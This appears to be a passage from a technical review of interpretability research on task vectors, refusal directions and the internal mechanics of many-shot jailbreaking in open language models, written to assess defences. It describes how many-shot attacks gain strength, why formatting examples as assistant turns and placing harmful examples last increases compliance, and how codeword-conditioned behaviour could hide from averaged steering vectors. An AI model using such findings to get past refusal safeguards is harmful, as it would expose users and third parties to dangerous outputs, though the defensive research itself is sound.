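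Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) controlled for the first of these problems in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and wrote each demonstration as a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:". They trained probes on the tokens that every prompt shares, which are the "Q", the "A", the colons and the line breaks. After at least one complete example, probes on almost any of these tokens could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt was demonstrating. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may have helped, but accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that draw on the same words.

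Li and colleagues then copied the activation at each kind of token into the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations. Only the activation from the colon just before the answer reliably made the model do the task. Activations from the other tokens gave close to zero accuracy on most tasks. The few exceptions were tasks such as picking the first of five words, where the answer can begin with the same token as the question.

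To check whether the probes found the same thing at the colon before the answer as at other tokens, Li and colleagues trained probes on the other tokens only and tested them on that colon. In the 27-billion-weight model, the probes identified every single-answer task perfectly, and the list tasks 75 to 81% of the time. So a readable label for the task persists through the prompt, including at the colon, the one token where the activation can also produce the behaviour. This label only partly overlaps with the effective vector. When Li and colleagues kept just the 20 directions along which the effective activations varied most, the probes remained almost perfect on the simpler tasks, but their accuracy on the list tasks fell to 35%.

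Some of Nadaf's vectors showed the opposite mismatch, steering the model towards answers that the logit lens couldn't decode beforehand. A persistent label is useful for an alarm, which can check it at many points in the conversation, but a probe's direction is a poor starting point for subtraction because the later layers may not use it.

### A vector that forms just before the answer

If the model doesn't hold an effective vector throughout the prompt, it must build one when it needs one. Li and colleagues call this a just-in-time representation. The vector appears at the colon before each answer and is mostly absent from the line break and "Q" that follow the answer.

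Li and colleagues extracted vectors after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, with each vector drawing on all the examples before it, and found that the later ones worked better on most tasks. The model also did better with more examples, and the vectors' accuracy stayed a fairly stable proportion of the model's own. The vectors for a given task tended to become more alike as examples accumulated in Gemma 3, but more varied in some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

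The two exceptions among the 14 tasks in Gemma 3 both involved counting. The model had to say how many of three words were colours ("snake, gold, indigo" should give "two") or how many were fruit. It got much better at both tasks with more examples, but in all three model sizes, vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of its accuracy. Counting was also difficult to transfer in Qwen3, as were translating English into French and picking the first of five words.

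Li and colleagues offer a few explanations for the failures on counting tasks. Counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that process may be spread over several tokens or layers. The experiment itself may also cause the failures, because overwriting the last token's state in a middle layer erases whatever the model has already computed there about the query. But adding a function vector erases nothing, and this didn't solve the problem in Qwen3 either. (Li and colleagues couldn't get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 at all.) The translation result is more surprising, since Todd and colleagues had extracted a working English-French vector from GPT-J. A task that one model represents in a single vector may be more spread out in another.

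A second limit appears with longer answers. On some tasks, such as giving antonyms for three words in a row, the vector from the colon kept working beyond the first word. When each word called for a different task, the vector did much worse and carried only the first one. In one such prompt, the model learned to answer "upper, Greece, artists" with "lower, Athens, artistes", which are an antonym, a capital and a French translation.

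The later parts have vectors of their own. In the demonstrations, a comma comes just before each later part of the answer. When Li and colleagues copied the activation at that comma into the same comma of an answer without demonstrations, accuracy on the next item was 20 to 46%, depending on the model. Accuracy on the items after that stayed below 2%. Copying the activation from the colon into the commas gave an accuracy under 0.5%. The comma vectors still restored less performance than vectors for single tasks do, and Li and colleagues suspect that the model needs information from the colon and the comma together. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They found several specific vectors where a compact account would predict one, and they read this as a sign that knowledge of the task is distributed.

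These results depend on copying one token's activation at one layer, so "absent" means only that this method found nothing. Some of the supposedly inactive tokens partly worked when their activations were moved to a different position. For instance, when Li and colleagues moved the activation at the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, it could restore some of the task. The tasks were also easy to divide into parts, which ordinary text often isn't.

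If harmful behaviour forms in the same way, relying on a single reset at the end of the prompt would be risky. An answer to a dangerous question may open with a polite sentence, go on to a list of materials and finish with instructions, and the model might build a new vector at each stage. The subtraction would then have to continue throughout the answer, with a different vector for each stage. Jailbreaks may be easier to stop than this suggests, because a refusal in the first few words tends to shape the rest of the answer. The problem would be worse for failures that begin partway through a long piece of work, after a normal opening.

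### Tasks that run both ways

A vector can also fail because the task is too complicated for it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one demonstration that the model has distilled from all the others. They derive this from simplified transformers, with linear attention and no other layers, which they trained to infer a linear rule from examples. Given inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$, one attention layer in such a model predicts the output for a new input $x$ as

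$$\hat y \;\propto\; \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\, x$$

Each demonstration contributes its output $y_i$, in proportion to how similar its input $x_i$ is to the new one. A task vector mixes the demonstrations before this step. It contains one blended input $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and one blended output $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, where $\beta_i$ is the weight of each demonstration, and the prediction becomes

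$$\hat y \;\propto\; \bar y\, \bar x^\top x$$

The matrix $\bar y\,\bar x^\top$ has rank one, so the prediction for any query is a multiple of $\bar y$.

Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". Let $(1,0)$ stand for the small letter and $(0,1)$ for the capital. With one demonstration in each direction, the full sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

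which swaps the two, as it should. Blending the demonstrations first, with equal weights, gives $(1,1)$ for both the input and the output, and therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns both "a" and "A" into $(1,1)$, so the model could predict which letter to write but not which case. Unequal weights don't help, because they shift both predictions towards the same case. More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y$ equals $x$ or $-x$.

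Taken literally, the argument also rules out tasks that task vectors handle well, such as naming capitals. A rank-one matrix can't map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo unless the vectors for the two cities lie along the same line. A real model has already learned the capitals, so the task vector only has to select which kind of fact to look up. The simplified transformer can therefore suggest predictions about real models, but it doesn't describe how they answer.

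Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, with ten demonstrations per prompt. They combined tasks with their opposites, so the model had to infer the direction from the query.

| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letter to capital | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| "Go" to "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
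| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Present to past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |

Switching case is the clearest result. The model did it perfectly with demonstrations, but with the vector it wrote the right letter, often in the wrong case, as in the matrix example. The past tense is much weaker evidence, because the model scored only 52% even with demonstrations. The vector did carry two tasks, as the theory predicts. Copying a letter, where $y = x$, kept 98% accuracy, and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as the case $y = -x$, fell only from 83% to 73%.

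A simpler explanation does not involve rank. The vector comes from a prompt that ends in a dummy query, and by the last token the model may have already computed whether that query needs a capital or a small letter. If the dummy is a small letter, the vector may encode "write a capital". It would then be right for about half of the test queries, close to the 55% that Dong and colleagues observed. This would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that models build a vector for the step immediately ahead. If this explanation is right, vectors from small-letter and capital dummies would point in different directions, so it should be possible to tell the two explanations apart.

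In real models, a task vector is only loosely equivalent to a single demonstration, and it usually works much better than a random example from the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 85% on a set of grammar tasks with a vector and no demonstrations, compared with 56% with one ordinary demonstration and no vector. On translation, it scored 74% with the vector and 58% with the demonstration. On general knowledge, the two scores were almost equal.

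In the matrix example, several vectors should do better than one, because one vector from each demonstration gives the two matrices in the first sum, and adding those restores the swap. Dong and colleagues tested this by replacing the state at every arrow in the prompt, using a separate vector for each, instead of only at the last arrow. With four demonstrations in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% without any vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with five. For Pythia, an open research model with 12 billion weights, the corresponding accuracies were 57.9%, 59.4% and 60.3%. On translation and grammar, the extra vectors sometimes made results slightly worse.

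Dong and colleagues call the gains "modest, though consistent". They think the extra vectors add little because only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt, so the model relies on it most. The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that several vectors together can carry a task that one can't. The two-way tasks remained the hardest group even with five vectors and four demonstrations.

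The failure also applies only to vectors that researchers extracted from prompts. Nobody in these experiments trained a vector to switch case, as Yang and colleagues did for other tasks. The later layers have access to whether the query is a capital, so a vector meaning "use the other case" may well exist, even if the model doesn't produce one from the demonstrations. Subtraction, though, is useful only with a vector that the model does produce from the context.

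Many harmful shifts don't need a two-way rule. A jailbreak that makes the model answer every question pushes all requests in the same direction, and the rank argument doesn't rule out a single vector carrying it. The argument matters more for conditional behaviour. A prompt might teach a model to comply when the request includes a codeword and to refuse otherwise. Averaging the activations over both kinds of request could then cancel out most of the shift, leaving a developer with a vector that looks harmless and doesn't remove the behaviour. The developer would first have to discover that a codeword existed, and would then need separate vectors for requests with and without it.

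### The same task in a different form

Nearly all the prompts so far have been lists of examples in a fixed layout, but attackers can use any form, such as invented dialogues, a direct instruction, a story or a questionnaire. It therefore matters in practice whether a vector from one form also works for another.

Most of Nadaf's vectors transferred well between phrasings, so small changes of wording seem to matter little, but changes to the form of the answer can matter a great deal. Cheng and Zhang got 0% when they transferred the capitals task into prompts that taught capitals followed by a full stop, and 0% again when they transferred letter counts from numerals to words ("5" to "five"). Yet activations transferred almost perfectly, in both directions, between prompts that labelled words "positive" or "negative" and prompts that used "good" or "bad".

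Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the output instead of the abstract task. Their evidence is suggestive, but they replaced whole activations, which include details of punctuation and length along with anything more abstract. A single direction within those activations might still transfer. Li and colleagues found a less drastic separation at the last token, where vectors for antonyms lay close together but could still be told apart by whether the prompt asked for one antonym, three antonyms, or an antonym followed by a different task.

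Replacing examples with instructions is a bigger change. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short written instructions as well as from demonstrations. Both kinds of vector made the model do the task, but they drew on parts of the model that only partly overlapped. So the instruction "give the opposite of each word" and a list of opposites can produce the same answers but different vectors.

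*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that the attention heads that represent a task in the same way across formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, are largely different from the heads that cause the model to perform the task. A developer who picks heads by activation patching on one format may therefore get heads that are specific to that format. Heads picked because they look the same in every format may detect the task reliably, but intervening on them may have only a weak effect.

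Two vectors can have the same effect on behaviour and still be poor substitutes for each other. Suppose that only the first of three coordinates affects whether the model complies with a harmful request. One context shifts the activations by $(1, 2, 0)$ and another shifts them by $(1, 0, 2)$. Both raise compliance equally, but the cosine similarity of the two shifts is only 0.2. Now suppose a developer builds a vector from the first context and uses it to reset the activations under the second. The reset removes

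$$\frac{(1,0,2)\cdot(1,2,0)}{1^2+2^2}\,(1,2,0) = (0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0)$$

which is a fifth of the change that matters. On the first context, the same reset would have removed all of it. Testing a vector only by adding it to ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal this, because both vectors would do equally well.

Real steering vectors show the same combination. A 2026 study of steering reliability compared vectors for the same behaviours derived from different types of prompt. The vectors didn't align, even though their average effects were similar. The effects also varied widely between samples, and in 29 to 43% of them steering moved the model in the wrong direction.

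The average effect of subtracting a vector can look good even when the subtraction makes some requests more dangerous. If it lowers a model's tendency to comply by three units on six requests and raises it by one unit on the other four, the average still falls by 1.4 units. A small increase may not change what the model writes, because the model may still be well short of complying. But an attacker who fails a few times can rephrase the question or try another, and will sooner or later reach the requests that the subtraction has made easier.

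## Many-shot jailbreaking: what changes inside the model

Many-shot jailbreaking is a good case for testing whether a compact representation inside the model carries a harmful shift in behavior, because researchers can change the attack's strength one example at a time. The harmful question at the end of the prompt stays the same, so any change in the answer or the activations must come from the examples before it.

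### How the attack grows

Counting harmful answers is a coarse way to track the attack, since the count stays near zero until the attack starts to work. Researchers therefore also take a fixed harmful answer and measure how improbable it is for the model. They compute the negative logarithm of the probability of each token and average it over the answer. For short, call this average the surprise. Anil and colleagues, who first described the attack in 2024, found in a range of models that the surprise falls as a power of the number of examples $n$, and Ackerman and Panickssery found the same in Llama 3.1 8B:

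$$\text{surprise}(n) \approx C\,n^{-a}$$

Doubling the number of examples always multiplies the surprise by the same factor, $2^{-a}$. If that factor were 0.9, a surprise of 2.00 after four examples would fall to 1.80 after eight, 1.62 after 16 and 1.46 after 32. Each drop is smaller than the last and takes twice as many extra examples, but the attack keeps getting stronger.

For a developer, $a$ matters more than $C$. Training that only raises $C$ makes the harmful answer less likely at every prompt length, but an attacker can compensate with a longer prompt. Lowering $a$ reduces the effect of each added example. Earlier work suggested that fine-tuning changes only $C$. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama on about 4,000 texts, including many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal, and this changed $a$ as well. On three of their four test sets, extra examples no longer made the harmful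 answer more likely. On the fourth, they estimate that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, which would take four times as many tokens as their prompts could hold.

The layout of the examples also matters. Chat prompts use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a company that hosts a model can strip these markers from user input. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced them with invented markers but kept the same harmful content, the untrained model stopped giving harmful answers on three of the four test sets, even with 48 examples. The examples evidently work much better when the layout presents them as the assistant's own earlier answers.

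The power law is compatible with both the compact and the diffuse account. It would also fit a Bayesian account, in which each example is evidence about what kind of assistant is answering.

### A drift across a map

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, kept one harmful question fixed and put between one and 16 harmful exchanges before it. They recorded the hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B at the last token of the prompt. To see where the state moved, they made a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted the map to harmful and harmless prompts without examples, which fall into separate regions, and then placed the states for the fixed question on it.

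After one harmful exchange, the states lay among those of the harmful prompts. They moved progressively closer to the harmless side after two, four and eight exchanges, and lay entirely on that side after 16. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack works by "accumulative vector addition", with each example moving the state a little further in a consistent direction. If so, a developer could monitor that direction or subtract it.

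The map shows the five points in the right order, but this doesn't establish that every example adds the same displacement. If every example did, going from eight examples to 16 would move the state eight times as far as going from one to two. A two-dimensional map also leaves out nearly all of a state with thousands of dimensions. The examples may move the state much further in directions the map doesn't show, and the change that affects the answer may be in those directions.

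The state's position on the map is also not a reliable sign that the model will comply. In both models, 16 examples were enough to move the fixed question to the harmless side. Yet with 32 examples, Qwen answered well under half of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful questions. (The paper gives both 22.0% and 39.5% for what appears to be the same test.) Unless the fixed question was unusually easy to jailbreak, the model must still refuse many questions that have crossed to the harmless side.

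Most importantly, Chen and colleagues never intervened on the drift. They didn't reset the state to its position without the examples, subtract the drift, or add it to a question asked without examples. Their experiment shows that the state correlates with the number of examples, but it doesn't measure how much of the jailbreak's effect would be reproduced by adding the drift or eliminated by removing it.

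### Does a prompt act like fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer takes pairs of questions and answers and adjusts the model's weights in whichever direction makes the answers more probable. On their account, the same pairs in a prompt shift the activations almost as if the model had gone through a small step of this training, although the weights stay the same. They write the shift in the activations for a question $x$ after $N$ examples as

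$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $g_i$ stands for the gradient terms from example $i$.

The formula divides the sum by $N$, so the shift is an average. If all the examples pull in about the same direction $g$, the shift is $-\eta g$ whether there is one example or 16. If they pull in somewhat different directions, a larger $N$ makes the shift steadier but, on average, slightly smaller. The formula therefore doesn't predict the drift it should explain, which grows with the number of examples. The shift could still grow if $\eta$ rose with $N$, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that.

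Their formula for ordinary fine-tuning uses a plain sum instead, so 16 similar examples would move the state 16 times as far as one. But the approximation holds only for small shifts, so it becomes less reliable as the attack becomes stronger. A sum also doesn't produce the power law by itself. If the shift fed directly into the log-odds of a one-word harmful answer, the surprise would fall linearly at first and then exponentially.

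The derivation also assumes much of what it is meant to show, because it defines the state with the examples in the prompt as the state after a training step. Chen and colleagues justify this with an earlier result that the tokens in a prompt change a layer's output as if they had changed its weights. That result holds for any prompt, and the equation has no term that favours harmful answers. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the same 16 exchanges and check whether its activations move in the same direction as when the exchanges are in the prompt.

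### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues based a simple defence on this theory. If harmful examples push the state one way, an example of a refusal should push it back. They add one fixed exchange to every prompt, in which a user asks how to get past security checks and the assistant declines. The table shows how often Llama then gave harmful answers to HarmBench questions under a many-shot attack.

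| Place of the added refusal | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final question | 4.2% |

Placing the refusal at the end also reduced harmful answers from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen and from 10.2% to 4.5% in OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It hardly affected ordinary use. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it wrongly refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

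This looks good as a defence, although an automated judge scored the answers and the attackers didn't adapt to it. It is weak evidence for the theory, because the order of the examples shouldn't matter if their shifts are simply added together, yet the position of the refusal accounted for most of the effect. The theory would at least need to give later examples more weight.

A refusal placed after the question $x$ can't change the activations at the question, because each token in these models can draw only on the text before it. It can affect only later tokens, including the one where the model starts its answer. This also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' description of the correction as a second shift, added to the harmful one at $x$. They don't report where the state lies on their map after they add the refusal.

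A simpler explanation is that the model keeps refusing because it has just seen the assistant refuse. It seems unlikely that the model is ignoring the original question because another exchange has come after it, since the mathematics scores show that Llama kept solving problems that came before the refusal.

### Harmless examples also move the state

Some of the drift may be unrelated to harm. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) measured how demonstrations shift the activations in a harmless puzzle. They assigned a fruit name to each point on a small grid and gave Qwen3 models a random walk over the grid, written as a list of fruits. The model had to work out which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Each demonstration was a complete puzzle with the fruits in different places, so the model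 couldn't copy an answer. Giving the models up to 32 demonstrations made them better at the task.

Matsutani and colleagues then compared the activations for the same fruits in the same final walk, with and without the earlier puzzles. They call the average difference the shot vector. As they added demonstrations, the activations moved steadily, and in similar directions for different walks. On a two-dimensional map, the movement looks much like the drift Chen and colleagues found.

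Matsutani and colleagues recorded the activations at the fruits, not at the last token of the prompt, and their map didn't separate harmful from harmless prompts. So the shot vector isn't evidence that harmless examples would move a harmful question towards the harmless region. But it shows why Chen and colleagues' experiment needs a control in which 16 harmless exchanges precede the same harmful question.

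In the puzzles, a probe could recover the layout of the grid from the activations about equally well with or without demonstrations. But erasing the layout, compared with erasing random directions, did more damage when there were demonstrations. So the demonstrations seem to have made the model rely more on information it already had. Matsutani and colleagues erased the layout and not the shot vector, so we don't know whether the shift itself caused this. Harmful examples might do the reverse, making the model's answer depend less on the information that a request is harmful, even though the model still has it.

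### How compact is refusal?

A jailbreak may work by changing the model's tendency to refuse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues extracted a refusal direction by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at a chosen layer and token position. They showed that adding this direction to the model's activations makes it refuse more and that removing it suppresses refusals.

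Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, asked how much of the model is involved in refusal, using the same version of Qwen as Chen and colleagues. They treated the model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to a later component. They measured what they call the coordinate, the projection of the layer 15 activations onto the refusal direction. They then removed the direction throughout the model and looked for the connections needed to restore the coordinate.

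Keeping only a connected set of 699 of the 260,956 connections at their normal values recovered 98.8% of the lost coordinate, and disrupting only those 699 removed 93.9% of it. These two figures are similar to the share reproduced and the share removed, but here the outcome is a number inside the model and the cause is the experimenters' own intervention.

To see how much refusal depends on the coordinate, they disrupted a different, larger set of connections, the 3,000 with the highest scores. They then restored only the coordinate at layer 15, at every token of the prompt. The table gives the average log-odds of refusal for 64 harmful prompts.

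| Condition | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 4.94 |
| 3,000 random connections disrupted | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| 3,000 selected connections disrupted | −9.73 |
| Selected connections disrupted, coordinate restored | 4.10 |
| Selected connections disrupted, whole state restored | 4.94 |

Restoring one number per token recovered 94.2% of the loss:

$$\frac{4.10 - (-9.73)}{4.94 - (-9.73)} \approx 0.942$$

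This is good evidence that refusal depends on a compact signal in the middle of this model. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say the result doesn't show that all natural refusal is one-dimensional, because it depends on the connections they disrupted and on a score taken at the end of the prompt. They studied only one model, and the way they recovered the coordinate after deleting it may differ from how the model first forms it from a harmful request.

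### Why refusal may not be the carrier

If refusal depends so heavily on one coordinate, most successful jailbreaks will probably lower it, so a low value after 48 harmful examples would be unsurprising. In late layers, it might mean only that the model is about to comply. The 94.2% doesn't establish whether the low value explains the jailbreak, because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had chosen the connections for their effect on the coordinate, and restoring it therefore repaired damage aimed at it. A many-shot prompt may lower the coordinate and also change other things that favour a harmful answer.

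Their results on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, show how large the gap can be. Steering the model along a sycophancy direction in layer 20 had a strong effect, lowering its sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. They then compared a prompt instruction that called for sycophantic answers with one that didn't, and measured how the instruction changed the model's preference between two stored answers. With the sycophantic instruction still in place, they reset parts of the layer-20 state to their values under the other instruction.

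| Part of the state reset | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| The coordinate along the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| The whole state | 80.8% |

The first row gives the measure needed here, the share removed from a harmful shift that a prompt caused. A direction that halves sycophancy when the model is steered along it carries less than a third of that shift. Even the whole state doesn't account for all of the shift, perhaps because later layers can still read the instruction. The same experiment with many-shot prompts and the refusal coordinate would show how much of the jailbreak the refusal coordinate carries.

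If restoring the coordinate removed nearly all of the jailbreak, we would know where the effect of the examples ends up, but not how they produce it. Hundreds of heads might lower the coordinate together, or the examples might first change the character the model adopts, which then reduces refusal. A developer who only wants to restore refusals may not need to know which explanation is correct.

But many-shot prompts can also cause failures that have little to do with refusal. In one of Ackerman and Panickssery's test sets, the assistant in the examples insults the user, and adding more examples again made insulting answers more likely. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests has no obvious connection with insults. If one vector mediates both kinds of failure, it probably acts earlier in the model's computation than that direction.

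### Harmfulness and refusal

Chen and colleagues call the two regions of their map harmful and harmless, but for ordinary prompts the model also refuses the requests in the first region and answers those in the second. The drift might therefore mean that the model no longer represents the question as harmful, or just that it is about to answer.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones that they refuse. They examined activations at two positions in two Llama models and an earlier Qwen. At the last token of the user's request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, whether or not the model refused it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model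 would refuse. Deleting those markers lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that much of the refusal signal forms at the markers.

They also computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction by taking the difference in means at each position. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, although adding either one could make the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the directions, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

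Chen and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the prompt, where they reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may resemble harmless prompts there only because the model accepts both. That would explain the drift even if the model's representation of the question didn't change.

Zhao and colleagues found such a separation in some jailbreaks. Elaborate prompt templates and strings of optimised nonsense lowered the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high, whereas persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. They didn't test many-shot prompts, but one could easily do so by reading the activations at the last token of the harmful question as the number of examples grows.

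Their fine-tuning results also bear on Chen and colleagues' theory. After training on up to 400 harmful examples, the models began accepting new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal for those requests hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal signal. If a many-shot prompt acted like fine-tuning, we might expect the states to move just as little, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment they crossed from one region to the other. These results are in tension with the theory but don't refute it, because the experiments used different measures and models.

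The harmfulness signal may help developers detect jailbreaks better than the refusal signal does. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to spot unsafe requests. On Qwen, their detector caught 75.0% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard, but only 53.5% of template jailbreaks, compared with 91.4%. Its performance against many-shot attacks would depend on whether the examples leave the harmfulness signal intact.

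### Which heads are involved?

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied how language models process false demonstrations. According to the summary in Dai and Patel's *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), they found that the demonstrations' influence emerges late in the model and is associated with "false induction heads", attention heads that copy misleading content from the context.

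Copying can explain only part of a many-shot jailbreak, because the final question is new and the prompt contains no answer to it. Induction heads could still copy the way the earlier answers begin, and a cheerful opening might lead the model to comply.

Dai and Patel's own experiments suggest that copying the opening and complying are partly separate. They began every answer in the examples with a fixed phrase and checked whether the model used it too. When Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful questions, it still began 86.9% of its refusals with "Answer:" if the examples did, and 51.5% with a phrase that promised help if the examples used that phrase. Google's Gemma 4 31B used the helpful phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. So in Llama, the heads that copy the opening can be fully active even when the model refuses.

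Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained each attention head to distribute its attention over the words of a request in the same way whether or not misleading text surrounded it. The training changed only the attention weights. On average across five open models, it increased resistance to jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in other instructions, so how heads distribute their attention matters for those jailbreaks. But these weren't many-shot attacks, and because the training acted on every layer, the result doesn't single out a small group of heads.

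Gautam and colleagues also found that the effect of such training can be compact in a smaller Gemma model. They tested questions where the user suggests a wrong answer that the original model accepts but the trained model doesn't. Copying a single mid-layer activation from a trained model into the original recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. As with any such intervention, this shows only that a compact correction can work, not that the misleading suggestion acted through a compact vector.

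### What a mixture of examples teaches

A model can learn at least two things from a harmful example: that the assistant does what the user asks, and that it does so even when the request is harmful. Dai and Patel separated these by mixing harmful exchanges with harmless ones, in which a user asks an ordinary question and gets a helpful answer. They asked 1,404 harmful questions, each with two random selections of examples.

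If the models had learned only to comply, the mixture wouldn't matter as long as the total number of examples stayed the same. It did matter in all four models, although OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B rarely complied whatever the mixture. Dai and Patel next kept 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples and varied the number of harmless ones. They summarised the results with the equation

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

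where $P$ is the chance of a compliant answer, $N_h$ the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples reduce harmful compliance.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Effect of adding harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | Less harmful compliance |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | Less harmful compliance |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 | No significant effect |
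| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.032 | Slightly more harmful compliance |

With natural logarithms, the figure for Llama means that 31 harmless examples would lower a 60% compliance rate to about 45%. The harmless examples came first, so they didn't move the harmful ones further from the final question. For Llama and Gemma, this result rules out the idea that any long list of helpful answers makes the model less likely to refuse.

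It also rules out the simplest compact account for those two models, in which every helpful answer adds a little of the same "comply" vector. A single direction could still carry the effect if harmless examples pushed the other way along it. Dai and Patel suggest something similar, that ordinary exchanges reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the two kinds of example push opposite ways along one direction or act along two separate directions. To find out, researchers would have to record the activations while varying the mixture of examples.

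Any such sum must also give more weight to later examples. With 32 examples of each kind, compliance was higher when the harmful ones came last than when they came first, by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle gave about the same result as putting them first, so compliance seems to depend on having harmful examples close to the final question. This fits the weighted sums that Wang and colleagues found in simple tasks, and may partly explain why the refusal Chen and colleagues tested worked only at the end.

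The effect of the examples also depends on how the model was trained. Dai and Patel compared intermediate versions of OLMo, an open research model whose developers release them. In the version trained only to imitate good answers, harmless examples made harmful compliance more likely ($\beta_2 = +0.092$). This effect disappeared after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Dai and Patel leave open whether this training changed how the model represents the examples or only how it acts on them. A vector that captures the jailbreak in one version may therefore not work in the next.

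These results also make it harder to choose a baseline for a reset. For Llama and Gemma, a harmless context of equal length isn't neutral, since harmless exchanges make harmful compliance less likely. Resetting a vector to its value in that context, rather than its value for a bare question, could push the model further towards refusal and so overstate how much of the jailbreak the vector carries. Comparing resets to both baselines would show how much of the apparent effect comes from the harmless examples.

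## Personas taught by examples, with steering added

Examples in a prompt can teach a model a character as well as a task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used examples to teach models five unpleasant or gloomy characters while steering the models towards or away from each one. The examples and the steering combined so regularly that a formula with four adjustable numbers predicts how often the models gave the character's answer. The experiment doesn't establish that the examples work by moving the model's activations along the steering vector, but one further measurement could test this.

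### The questionnaire

The characters come from five existing sets of 1,000 questions on psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". A psychopath, for instance, would answer "Yes" to a statement about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. The character answers "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model can't adopt the character by agreeing with everything.

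Bigelow and colleagues put up to 128 of these questions in the prompt, each with the character's answer, formatted as earlier turns between a user and the assistant. They then asked a new question and recorded the probability of each answer. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

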